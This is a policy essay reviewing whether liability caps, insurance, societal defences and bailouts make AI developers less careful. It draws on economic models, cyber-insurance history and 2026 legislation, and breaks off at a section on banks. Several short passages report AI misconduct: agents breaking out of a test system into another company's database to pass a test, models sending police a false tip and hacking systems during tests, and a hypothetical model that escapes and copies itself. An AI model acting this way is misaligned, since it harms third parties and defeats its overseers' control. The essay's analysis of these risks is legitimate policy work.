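A delay helps only if defenders use it. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to disclose flaws more slowly because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. Even a finished fix can help attackers if it is published before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The AI model GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes. With about $1,000 of computing, it could build a website that let an attacker read the files of anyone who visited with an unpatched browser.

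Hacking is also an unusually favourable case for early access. As Just Security points out, a model that finds flaws for attackers can almost as readily help defenders patch them at scale. Vaccines take longer to test, manufacture and distribute than patches. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

More broadly, they describe resilience efforts for AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm. Known funding is also small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AISI awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in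 generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it will support. All this weakens the claim that withholding defences would greatly reduce protection, and it gives developers a reason not to count on those defences.

An early, informal test came in autumn 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no step change in risk. Within weeks, "Black October" brought a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" described an expensive and turbulent adjustment. So far the harm looks like something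 people can adapt to, but it is too soon to be confident.

Some harms would leave little chance to adapt. Defences usually improve because people learn from earlier attacks, which doesn't help if the first attack starts a pandemic that kills millions. Bernardi and colleagues worry about damage that becomes permanent if nobody stops it early, such as mass unemployment that destabilises a society. Toner says that adaptation may not be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. For dangers like these, a few months' delay at the frontier could matter far more than in the calculation above, and so could anything that made developers less willing to wait.

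### Wider release as a goal

Most of these authors want caution from developers as well as defences, and would be unlikely to support a developer that cited society's defences as a reason to drop its own precautions. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society time to adapt, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. *Beyond the Binary* calls preparing for misuse of open-weight models "not a concession to failure", but insists that such preparation must reinforce AI governance rather than replace it.

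Bernardi's group hopes that defences will let people use AI more freely. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of its members, uses cars as an analogy. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to factors such as airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

Others argue openly for wider release now. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that closed models with strong hacking abilities should be widely available under monitoring, and that American companies should release open weights more aggressively. Saxe reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers and can check their software before releasing it. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai has made a similar case, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced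 defensive tools too. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain and three other countries, no longer believe anyone can confine strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

On this view, it would be a success if developers released more models after defences improved, as long as the models' benefits exceeded the harm that the defences did not prevent.

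### Who pays for the defences

The case for resilience offers less insight into developers' incentives. Bernardi and colleagues hold the spread of AI fixed, so their framework leaves out changes in what developers release. The penalties they propose are for people who misuse AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They object to restrictions partly because these burden toolmakers rather than the criminals who do the harm. They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies on its own authority. But if taxpayers and hospitals pay for all the defences, a developer that releases a more dangerous model raises their costs but not its own.

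Bengio and colleagues come closest to addressing this. They write that developers, which don't bear the full cost of the risks they create, have limited incentive and ability to invest in resilience. Everyone else tends to underinvest too, because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely. They mention liability rules and insurance as ways to change who bears the cost, but don't recommend how much of it governments should bear.

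## The view that the terms of the safety net decide

One way to make developers bear more of the cost of their releases is to have them insure against the harm. Insurance can cause moral hazard, but an insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. A third group of researchers therefore thinks that insurance can make firms either more or less careful, depending on the provider, the coverage and the terms.

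The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the classic case for this view in 2012 and condensed it for the Cato Institute. They argue that insurers turn the vague threat of a lawsuit into specific precautions, each with a price. One example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. Owners have little reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars does, and insurers often give a 20 percent discount to owners who install one. An AI developer's precautions, too, mostly protect other people.

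### How insurance can raise or lower care

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, tries to explain why insurers sometimes make firms safer and sometimes fail to. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems and could profit if more companies bought cover. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it. The article also finds little reason to require companies to insure against small accidents that hurt their customers, the kind of cover AI insurers have sold so far.

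Trout starts with how careful a firm is before it buys insurance. A rational, well-informed firm that could pay for all the harm it caused would add precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. Real firms often do less, for instance because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. The further they fall short, the more an insurer could improve their precautions.

Buying insurance then creates moral hazard, which can be stronger the more the insurer agrees to pay. The insurer can respond by making the firm pay the first part of each loss (a deductible), charging riskier firms more, inspecting them, or requiring certain precautions. It can also refuse to insure a firm, or refuse to pay if the firm broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also research safer technology or lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did to make airbags compulsory.

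Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect if these efforts raise care by more than the cover lowers it, and a net hazard effect if they don't. Suppose that the ideal level of care is 100, that a firm without insurance takes 60, and that cover lowers this to 45. If the insurer then raises it to 75, the firm is safer than it was without insurance. If the insurer raises it only to 55, it has offset part of the drop, but the firm would have been more careful without insurance. If the firm had started at 100, the insurer could at best have restored the care that its cover removed.

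In the example of the release worth 2 billion dollars, whether the developer buys the filter can depend on how an insurer sets the premium. The filter cost 200 million dollars and cut the chance of 400 billion in harm from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, an expected saving of 400 million. If an insurer covered the whole loss and took that saving off the premium, the developer would buy the filter. If the insurer based the premium on the developer's revenue instead, the filter would save the developer nothing. The policy would then need a deductible above 200 billion dollars for the filter to save the developer more than it cost.

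But no insurer would cover $400 billion. Trout estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. A fair premium for that much would be $200 million, which is too little to stop a developer that gains $2 billion from releasing, and the filter would lower the premium by only $20 million. The insurer could still require the filter as a condition of cover, since the developer would pay for it. That works only if the developer needs the policy and can't get one from a less demanding insurer. So for the largest disasters, an insurer's conditions and inspections are likely to matter more than its prices.

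### Why AI developers may take too little care

Trout had earlier argued that the main problem with AI developers was that they might be judgment-proof, but the 2025 article concludes that other problems seem at least as serious. A $20 billion bill could bankrupt some start-ups but not companies such as Microsoft or Google, and Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

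Companies racing for market share neglect work on rare catastrophes because, unlike the many precautions that also make a product better, it rarely wins customers. A company that does safety research also bears the cost while competitors share the results. The industry shares a reputation too. An AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would hurt every developer, including the careful ones, so each has a reason to leave the expense of caution to the others. Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare dangers, and that the fastest developer may be the one that underestimates them most. Developers may also come to expect a government rescue as AI becomes more important to the economy and national security.

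Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that these problems have made developers careless. Trout cites reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be given more priority. This evidence doesn't show how much care would be ideal, but it suggests that insurers could get developers to take more.

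Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not correct the effects of a race, because each firm would still face the same trade-off between safety and speed. Insurers, which have no stake in which developer wins, could help by paying for safety research and imposing the same minimum standards on every competitor.

### Rare disasters that strike outsiders

Trout expects insurers to do the most good where an accident would be rare, cause more than $100 million in damage, and hurt people who are not the developer's customers. One example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

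Customers can punish a company for an unreliable product. Businesses will hesitate to use a chatbot that keeps inventing facts, so the developer that solves the problem will gain an advantage. People who are not customers cannot take their business elsewhere, so they depend on the developer's conscience, on regulators and on the courts. Rare harms are also harder for developers to learn from. A firm learns quickly from accidents that happen every month, but a manager who holds a post for a few years may never see a catastrophe.

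Insurers have more reason to think about such events. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive foreseeable losses in 199 years out of 200. In a new market they often sell small policies and learn from the claims, but an insurer that has promised billions can't safely wait for the first disaster. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers.

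But insurers usually prefer not to cover such risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. An exclusion causes no moral hazard, but it also means no insurer is checking for the danger. Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer enough cover for AI catastrophes unless governments intervene.

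Trout is also less hopeful about insurance for deliberate harm. A criminal can't insure an attack, and attackers adapt to defences. A developer might insure its own liability for failing to prevent misuse, but the insurer would have to predict what criminals will do as well as how careful the developer is. The argument is therefore stronger for a model that escapes from a test than for one that helps someone hack a hospital.

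### Which insurers make the most effort

Some insurers do more than others to reduce the same risk. Trout finds that the best records mostly belong to mutual insurers, which their customers own. The customers share the savings from fewer accidents and can pressure careless members. Specialist insurers also tend to do well. Those that cover nuclear plants, for example, employ engineers and inspect the plants.

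Competition can weaken these efforts. An insurer that helps a customer become safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the help. A single insurer for a whole industry keeps more of the benefit. But if the law holds firms liable only when they fall below the industry's usual standards, that insurer has a reason to keep those standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault.

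Large technology companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects this to do almost nothing for safety, since the parent controls the insurer and any loss stays within the group. He expects the most moral hazard from public compensation funds that charge a flat rate, because a firm pays the same however careful it is. One example is the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel.

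### The sceptics and the record of cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they doubt that insurers often do more than limit a problem that insurance itself creates. They argue, for instance, that a deductible should not count as insurers regulating their customers, because it is the part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. They also made the point about rivals taking customers whom another insurer has made safer.

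Trout reviews research that describes several failures of this kind. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing. Insurers that cover discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits, which is easier than making a workplace fair. Liability insurers pay for successful claims rather than for all harm, so good legal work can save them as much money as good safety engineering.

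Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, may be the closest precedent for AI. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to discuss expanding the market. The government hoped insurers would learn from past claims which protections worked, then reward customers who adopted them. Because insurers renew policies every year, they could also keep up with new threats faster than legislators.

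The market grew, but insurers struggled to get the data they needed on attacks. The law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so many incidents stayed secret. Insurers' records also went out of date quickly because hackers changed their tactics. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, took insurers by surprise. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

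Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied mainly on long questionnaires about matters such as encryption and whether staff needed a second form of identification to log in. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have left some old accounts unprotected. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers avoided more accurate checks for fear that annoyed customers would go to a competitor. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay much the same as before.

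Some of the most useful information never reached insurers. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers provided sometimes did not want anyone to record which protections had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* reports that some lawyers told investigators to give their findings orally instead of writing a report. Some withheld reports from the client's own computer staff, who needed them to prevent the next attack. These accounts show how an insurer could save money while leaving its customer, and everyone who depended on that customer, less safe, but they come partly from preliminary conversations and don't establish how common the practice is.

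Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance. Companies have little reason to publicise harm from AI, and victims may not know that AI was involved. An AI system is harder to assess than an ordinary computer network, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. Because so many businesses rely on a few models, one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Cyber insurers responded to a similar danger by limiting their cover and excluding some of the worst events, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For most other risks, they would prefer governments to require reports, audits and tests before harm occurs.

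### Does insurance have to be accurate to help?

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have begun to learn. They now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and broadly agree on certain protections every customer should have. Insurers could also test AI models directly by trying to make them misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing how a nuclear reactor fails.

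Trout also argues that crudely priced insurance can be useful. Premiums based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems give it no reason to make each system safer, but they still make expansion more expensive. An industry that causes heavy losses will pay more, which could slow its race. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers find it hard to judge individual customers' risk.

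Schwarcz and Wolff would agree about the profits, since they say that crude prices may be enough to keep insurers solvent. But profit shows only that premiums cover claims, which they could still do if attacks became more common and premiums rose to match. Crude prices would also poorly reflect the danger of some of the riskiest releases. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn little from them, so a premium based on revenue would hardly change.

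In other respects the cyber record is an imperfect guide. Cyber insurers sold modest policies to thousands of companies, and inspecting each one closely would have been expensive. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and an insurer with billions at stake could afford to study each closely. The sceptics' evidence therefore applies more to insurance for the many businesses that use AI than to the large policies for developers that Trout has in mind. But hardly anyone sells such policies for AI, so Trout's case for them rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

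### Insurance without liability

All of this assumes that a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn against treating insurance as a substitute for liability. A company that doesn't expect courts to hold it responsible has no reason to buy liability insurance and too little reason to prevent harm.

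Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve this. If courts would never order a developer to pay, its liability insurer would never have to pay either. The right price for the policy would be close to zero however dangerous the model was, and the insurer would have no reason to inspect the model. A liability cap has a similar effect on losses above the limit. If a developer's liability is capped at 50 billion dollars, its insurer would pay no more for a disaster that did 400 billion in harm than for one that did 50 billion.

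Weil and Arnold are more hopeful about liability than Schwarcz and Wolff. They think it suits uncertain risks, because the penalty depends on the harm that occurs and the company can choose how to prevent it. They also oppose protecting developers from lawsuits in return for publishing information or accepting outside evaluations, since developers would have much less reason to take precautions that no rule required. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that once the law makes companies liable, insurers will take on the cost and may respond with lawyers instead of safeguards. Both could be right, because liability may be necessary to give insurers a stake in safety but not enough to make them act on it.

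Workplace insurance offers some support for combining liability with required insurance. Beginning in the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work regardless of fault and required them to insure. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 and partly credits insurers' inspectors and engineers. Better machinery would also have reduced injuries, so the trend alone can't show how much insurers contributed. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's past claims, especially at larger firms. But injuries at work are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers can price them much more easily than an AI catastrophe.

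### What each side should expect to find

Trout and the sceptics would both expect firms to take more risk when a government guarantees their losses for free or at a flat price. Evidence that banks did this would strengthen the case against guarantees of this kind, but it would not settle whether well-designed insurance makes firms safer.

If Trout is right, accidents should become rarer when firms that could not have paid for them must buy insurance priced according to their precautions. The improvement should be greatest where specialist or mutual insurers have large sums at stake. If the sceptics are right, insurers should mostly set prices by a firm's size, exclude the worst losses and compete by asking few questions. Safety might still improve, but mainly because of government rules, and successful lawsuits might decline faster than accidents. Weil and Arnold's argument implies that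 compulsory insurance should achieve little wherever firms are not legally liable.

The most useful cases are those in which insurance terms changed while safety rules stayed the same. Without such cases, researchers can easily credit an insurer with an improvement that a regulator caused, or blame the insurer for accidents that would have happened anyway.

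## What AI developers stand to lose today

A safety net can only weaken caution that is already there. If a developer expects to lose little in a disaster, a liability cap or the hope of a rescue won't make much difference to what it releases. The effect of a safety net therefore depends partly on how much developers could lose now, without further protection.

### Firms that can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that firms engage in too much risky activity and take too little care when they could not pay the full damages a court might order. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster causing damage worth ten times its assets costs it the same as one that only just bankrupts it. Firms that could not pay in full also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall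 on their victims.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has assets of $100 billion. Releasing its model early still adds a 1 percent chance of $400 billion in harm, an expected cost to society of $4 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected cost is only $1 billion. The table shows what the developer would do for three possible gains from early release, in billions of dollars.

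| Gain from early release | No cap (developer's expected cost is 1) | Cap of 50 (developer's expected cost is 0.5) | Society's net result if it releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Releases | Releases | −2 |
| 0.8 | Waits | Releases | −3.2 |
| 0.4 | Waits | Waits | −3.6 |

If the developer stands to gain $2 billion, it releases early even without a cap, so the cap only reduces the victims' compensation. If it stands to gain $0.8 billion, the fear of losing everything it owns keeps it from releasing early without a cap, and the cap halves that expected loss. A cap above $100 billion would change nothing, because the developer couldn't pay that much.

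By contrast, if defences cut the potential harm from $400 billion to $200 billion, society's expected cost halves but the developer's stays at $1 billion, so a developer that was waiting keeps waiting. With $0.8 billion to gain, it releases early only once the potential harm falls below $80 billion, and by then society gains from the release too. A limit on assets therefore doesn't create a "dangerous valley", in which defences make a release attractive to the developer before it is good for society. The valley in the earlier example appeared because the developer paid for 60 percent of the harm, whatever its size. Paying a fixed share fits harm that victims can't trace, or that courts don't recognise, better than it fits bankruptcy. Defences could therefore backfire because of gaps in the law, but not because of a developer's limited assets.

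Whether the developer installs its filter also depends on the legal standard. The filter costs $200 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion won't install it, because doing so reduces its expected liability by only $100 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would consider it careless to leave out the filter, the developer faces expected liability of $1 billion without it and none with it, so it installs the filter. Shavell likewise found that negligence can keep a firm careful when it has too few assets for strict liability to work. But this requires courts to know which precautions were reasonable. And once the developer has installed the filter, it has no legal reason to delay release, even though releasing early still imposes an expected $3.6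 billion of harm on others.

### What developers own and what insurers cover

The $100 billion in the example is too low for some developers and too high for others. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in mid-2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Start-ups had much less that a court could seize, because most of their value was in algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. These are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and employees in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements.

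An AI developer with a high valuation may still be unable to pay for a disaster it causes. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had lost an estimated $5 billion the year before. To pay $20 billion in damages, it would probably have had to raise money from investors just after causing a disaster. Trout thought investors might agree, or might rush to sell their shares. These companies have grown quickly since then, but an accident could still destroy a large part of a start-up's value just when the victims need compensation.

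Insurers would cover very little of a large loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI insurers offer each customer at most $25 million to $50 million. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. According to a 2025 assessment that CSIS cites, generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability: insurers can't put a ceiling on the possible loss, don't know how often losses will occur, and can't see how customers use and control their models.

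Older policies that do not mention AI offer little more protection against catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit how much the insurer pays for any one error. Developers therefore have hardly any insurance against the largest disasters, so it can't be making them much less careful about those disasters today, and insurers can't be making them much more careful either.

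Developers already have one safety net in their contracts. CSIS notes that these limit what business customers can recover from developers, so the customers, and sometimes the public, bear the remaining losses. But a contract can't bind people who never signed it. If criminals used a developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue, though it is much less clear whether it would win.

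### What courts could make them pay

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, have made this question urgent. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test system and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for who must pay for such harm or how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the business using an agent both shape what it does, so each can blame the other.

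The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026) that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody legally responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful about civil law. He told a Senate hearing that courts could apply long-established principles of liability to AI, and that federal consumer protection law could also help (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). But he still asked Congress to make developers strictly liable, which suggests limited confidence in what courts would do on their own.

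This uncertainty already works much like a cap. If the developer with $100 billion in assets thinks its victims have an even chance of winning, its expected cost falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would then release early for a gain of $0.8 billion, even without a legislated cap. Adding a $50 billion cap would lower its expected cost to $0.25 billion, which would change its decision only if its gain from early release were between $0.25 billion and $0.5 billion.

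The weaker liability law is now, the fewer releases a cap on liability would bring forward. But a cap would also stop courts from strengthening that law later, so it could do more damage in the long run than it does at first.

Courts have more influence over harm that victims can see and trace. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to a count cited by CSIS. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. These cases give developers good reason to be careful about how chatbots talk with children and where training data comes from. They are weaker evidence that developers fear lawsuits over a rare disaster, where many people might have contributed to the harm and victims might not know which model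 the attackers used.

From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to The Next Web's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Victims will still have to show that the software was defective. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent damaged its network.

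### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to use liability to achieve much of what new safety rules might otherwise achieve. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). A week later, he accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and said the government would refuse. He also called the Hugging Face attack the responsibility of OpenAI's management (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

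It is less clear whether the companies explicitly asked for a waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on developers to slow down and suggesting that the US government help make safety standards binding. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still chairs the president's science council, replied that companies should stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, who also opposed the companies' requests, listed different ones in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Her list included immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and a federal ban on state rules.

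Sacks's concern has some basis even if nobody requested a waiver. A regulator's approval would act as a loss-shifting safety net if it protected the developer from lawsuits, but not if victims could still sue.

The administration rejects new rules because it expects liability to keep developers careful, but liability can do that only if victims can win and developers can pay. In October, the White House's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not. Ketan (2026), in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, says the task force changed course in November and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting. This source, a post on a software company's news page, is thin evidence for a major reversal. Even if the post is right, limiting regulatory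 liability would not stop victims from suing.

### State fines and bills to limit liability

States have written more of the specific rules. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. State penalties are small so far. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to report their technology's risks and their safeguards. Fines can't exceed $1 million per violation, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this limit applies even when an incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The limit applies only to fines for breaking the reporting law, so victims can still sue. But if a developer expected to gain $800 million from an early release, a $1 million fine would barely reduce that gain.

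An Illinois General Assembly bill, *SB3444*, would have gone further and limited the lawsuits themselves. The developer of a frontier model would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train.

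Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the model helped someone build. The protection would therefore apply only to the worst harms. A developer that was careless but not reckless could have to pay for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but owe nothing for one that seriously injured 100. In the example, the developer's expected cost would drop from $1 billion to zero unless a court found it reckless, so any gain from releasing early would make it worthwhile for the developer.

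Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that proving a developer had caused harm intentionally would be very hard. The bill also had no means of enforcing the safety plans developers would publish. Experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass, and in May 2026 the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

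Illinois legislators instead advanced a bill that requires annual outside audits of large developers. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue under it, so only the state could enforce it. That omission is much less drastic than removing an existing right to sue.

At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed a narrower protection. It would shield developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients, provided the developer publishes specified information about the model and is not reckless. The bill rests on the assumption that a trained person can check the model's work, which is more plausible for a draft contract than for an agent that breaks into another company's database. Other proposals in Congress would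 increase developers' liability, in one draft even for developers that had taken reasonable care. The broadest proposed shield has stalled.

### Whether governments would rescue a developer

A company might also expect public help that no law promises. Trout calls the resulting incentive problem "charity hazard". In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" could help the company finance its chips and data centres. Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one. The next day Sacks, then still at the White House, wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the United States had at least five major developers and others would take the place of any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data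 centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong.

That exchange was about loans and business failure. Altman had discussed disasters separately, predicting in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". After the argument over Friar's remark, Altman explained that he meant catastrophes only a government could deal with, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. He also said that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

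If a government compensates victims only after the developer has paid all it can, the developer still loses everything it owns and has as much reason to be careful as it would without the compensation. If the government instead pays the damages so that the company and its shareholders survive, the developer's expected loss shrinks. A developer with $100 billion in assets that expected a 50% chance of such a rescue would act as if a law capped its liability at $50 billion.

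Sacks's reasoning is persuasive when one company fails and its competitors are healthy, but less so if the same event threatens all of them, or if the failing company runs systems that hospitals or the armed forces can't quickly replace. A promise made in 2025 also doesn't bind the officials who would have to decide on a bailout, as the history of bank bailouts shows. The government has refused developers both bailouts and a liability shield, but they may reasonably doubt that it would keep refusing in a crisis.

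### Other reasons to be careful

Besides facing lawsuits, AI developers can lose customers, staff, their freedom to sell a model and, in the worst case, their lives. Lawsuits alone would give them little reason to hold back a model over the risk of a rare disaster.

Customers have some power over AI developers. Trout notes that, in practice, a developer needs general liability and cyber insurance before large businesses will deal with it. But those customers mainly care about faults that would hurt them, and a model that helps a criminal attack someone else may work well for everyone who pays for it.

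Employees can do more damage to a company by leaving. In 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Staff can therefore overrule a board, but they used their power to bring Altman back rather than to delay a release. Many employees also own shares that gain value when the company succeeds, which may make them less willing to slow it down.

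Government action has probably been the most immediate threat. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw both on 12 June 2026 and could not restore them until 1 July. Losing its two best models for nearly three weeks is likely to cost a company that sells model access far more than the largest fine under SB 53. The loss is also immediate, whereas a lawsuit may take years. However, officials can use this power unpredictably, and a developer has more reason to be careful if it knows which precautions would keep its models on sale.

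More government action may follow. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported in December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models hacked other systems during tests. By contrast, the safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September are only "morally binding", in Trump's words.

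A liability cap would not directly remove any of these pressures. Good defences might weaken some of them, because officials have less reason to block a model that can do little damage. Weaker pressure would be reasonable if the defences worked, but dangerous if officials or developers overestimated them.

The heads of AI companies also have their own survival to consider. Altman told *Fortune* in September that there might be significant risk if the world and the companies building AI carried on as before, and he and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Bessent replied that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". But a developer that expects its rivals to continue may think stopping alone would hardly make its own people safer. If it thinks its restraint would reduce the danger, it has a reason for caution that insurance or a bailout would not remove.

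That fear applies to disasters that could kill almost everyone. It does much less to deter a developer from a release that might kill thousands of strangers or do $400 billion of damage but leave the developer's staff unharmed. In a disaster of that size, the developer could lose no more than its assets, its insurers would pay almost nothing, and the victims might not win in court.

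## Evidence from banks: deposit insurance and bailouts

A bank's owners are in much the same position as that developer. They can lose only what they invested, and any further loss falls on the bank's lenders, who are mostly depositors. Many governments insure depositors against these losses, and some have also rescued failing banks. These protections began or ended on known dates and often covered some banks but not others, so economists have been able to measure how banks respond to them.

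### Why a guarantee rewards gambling

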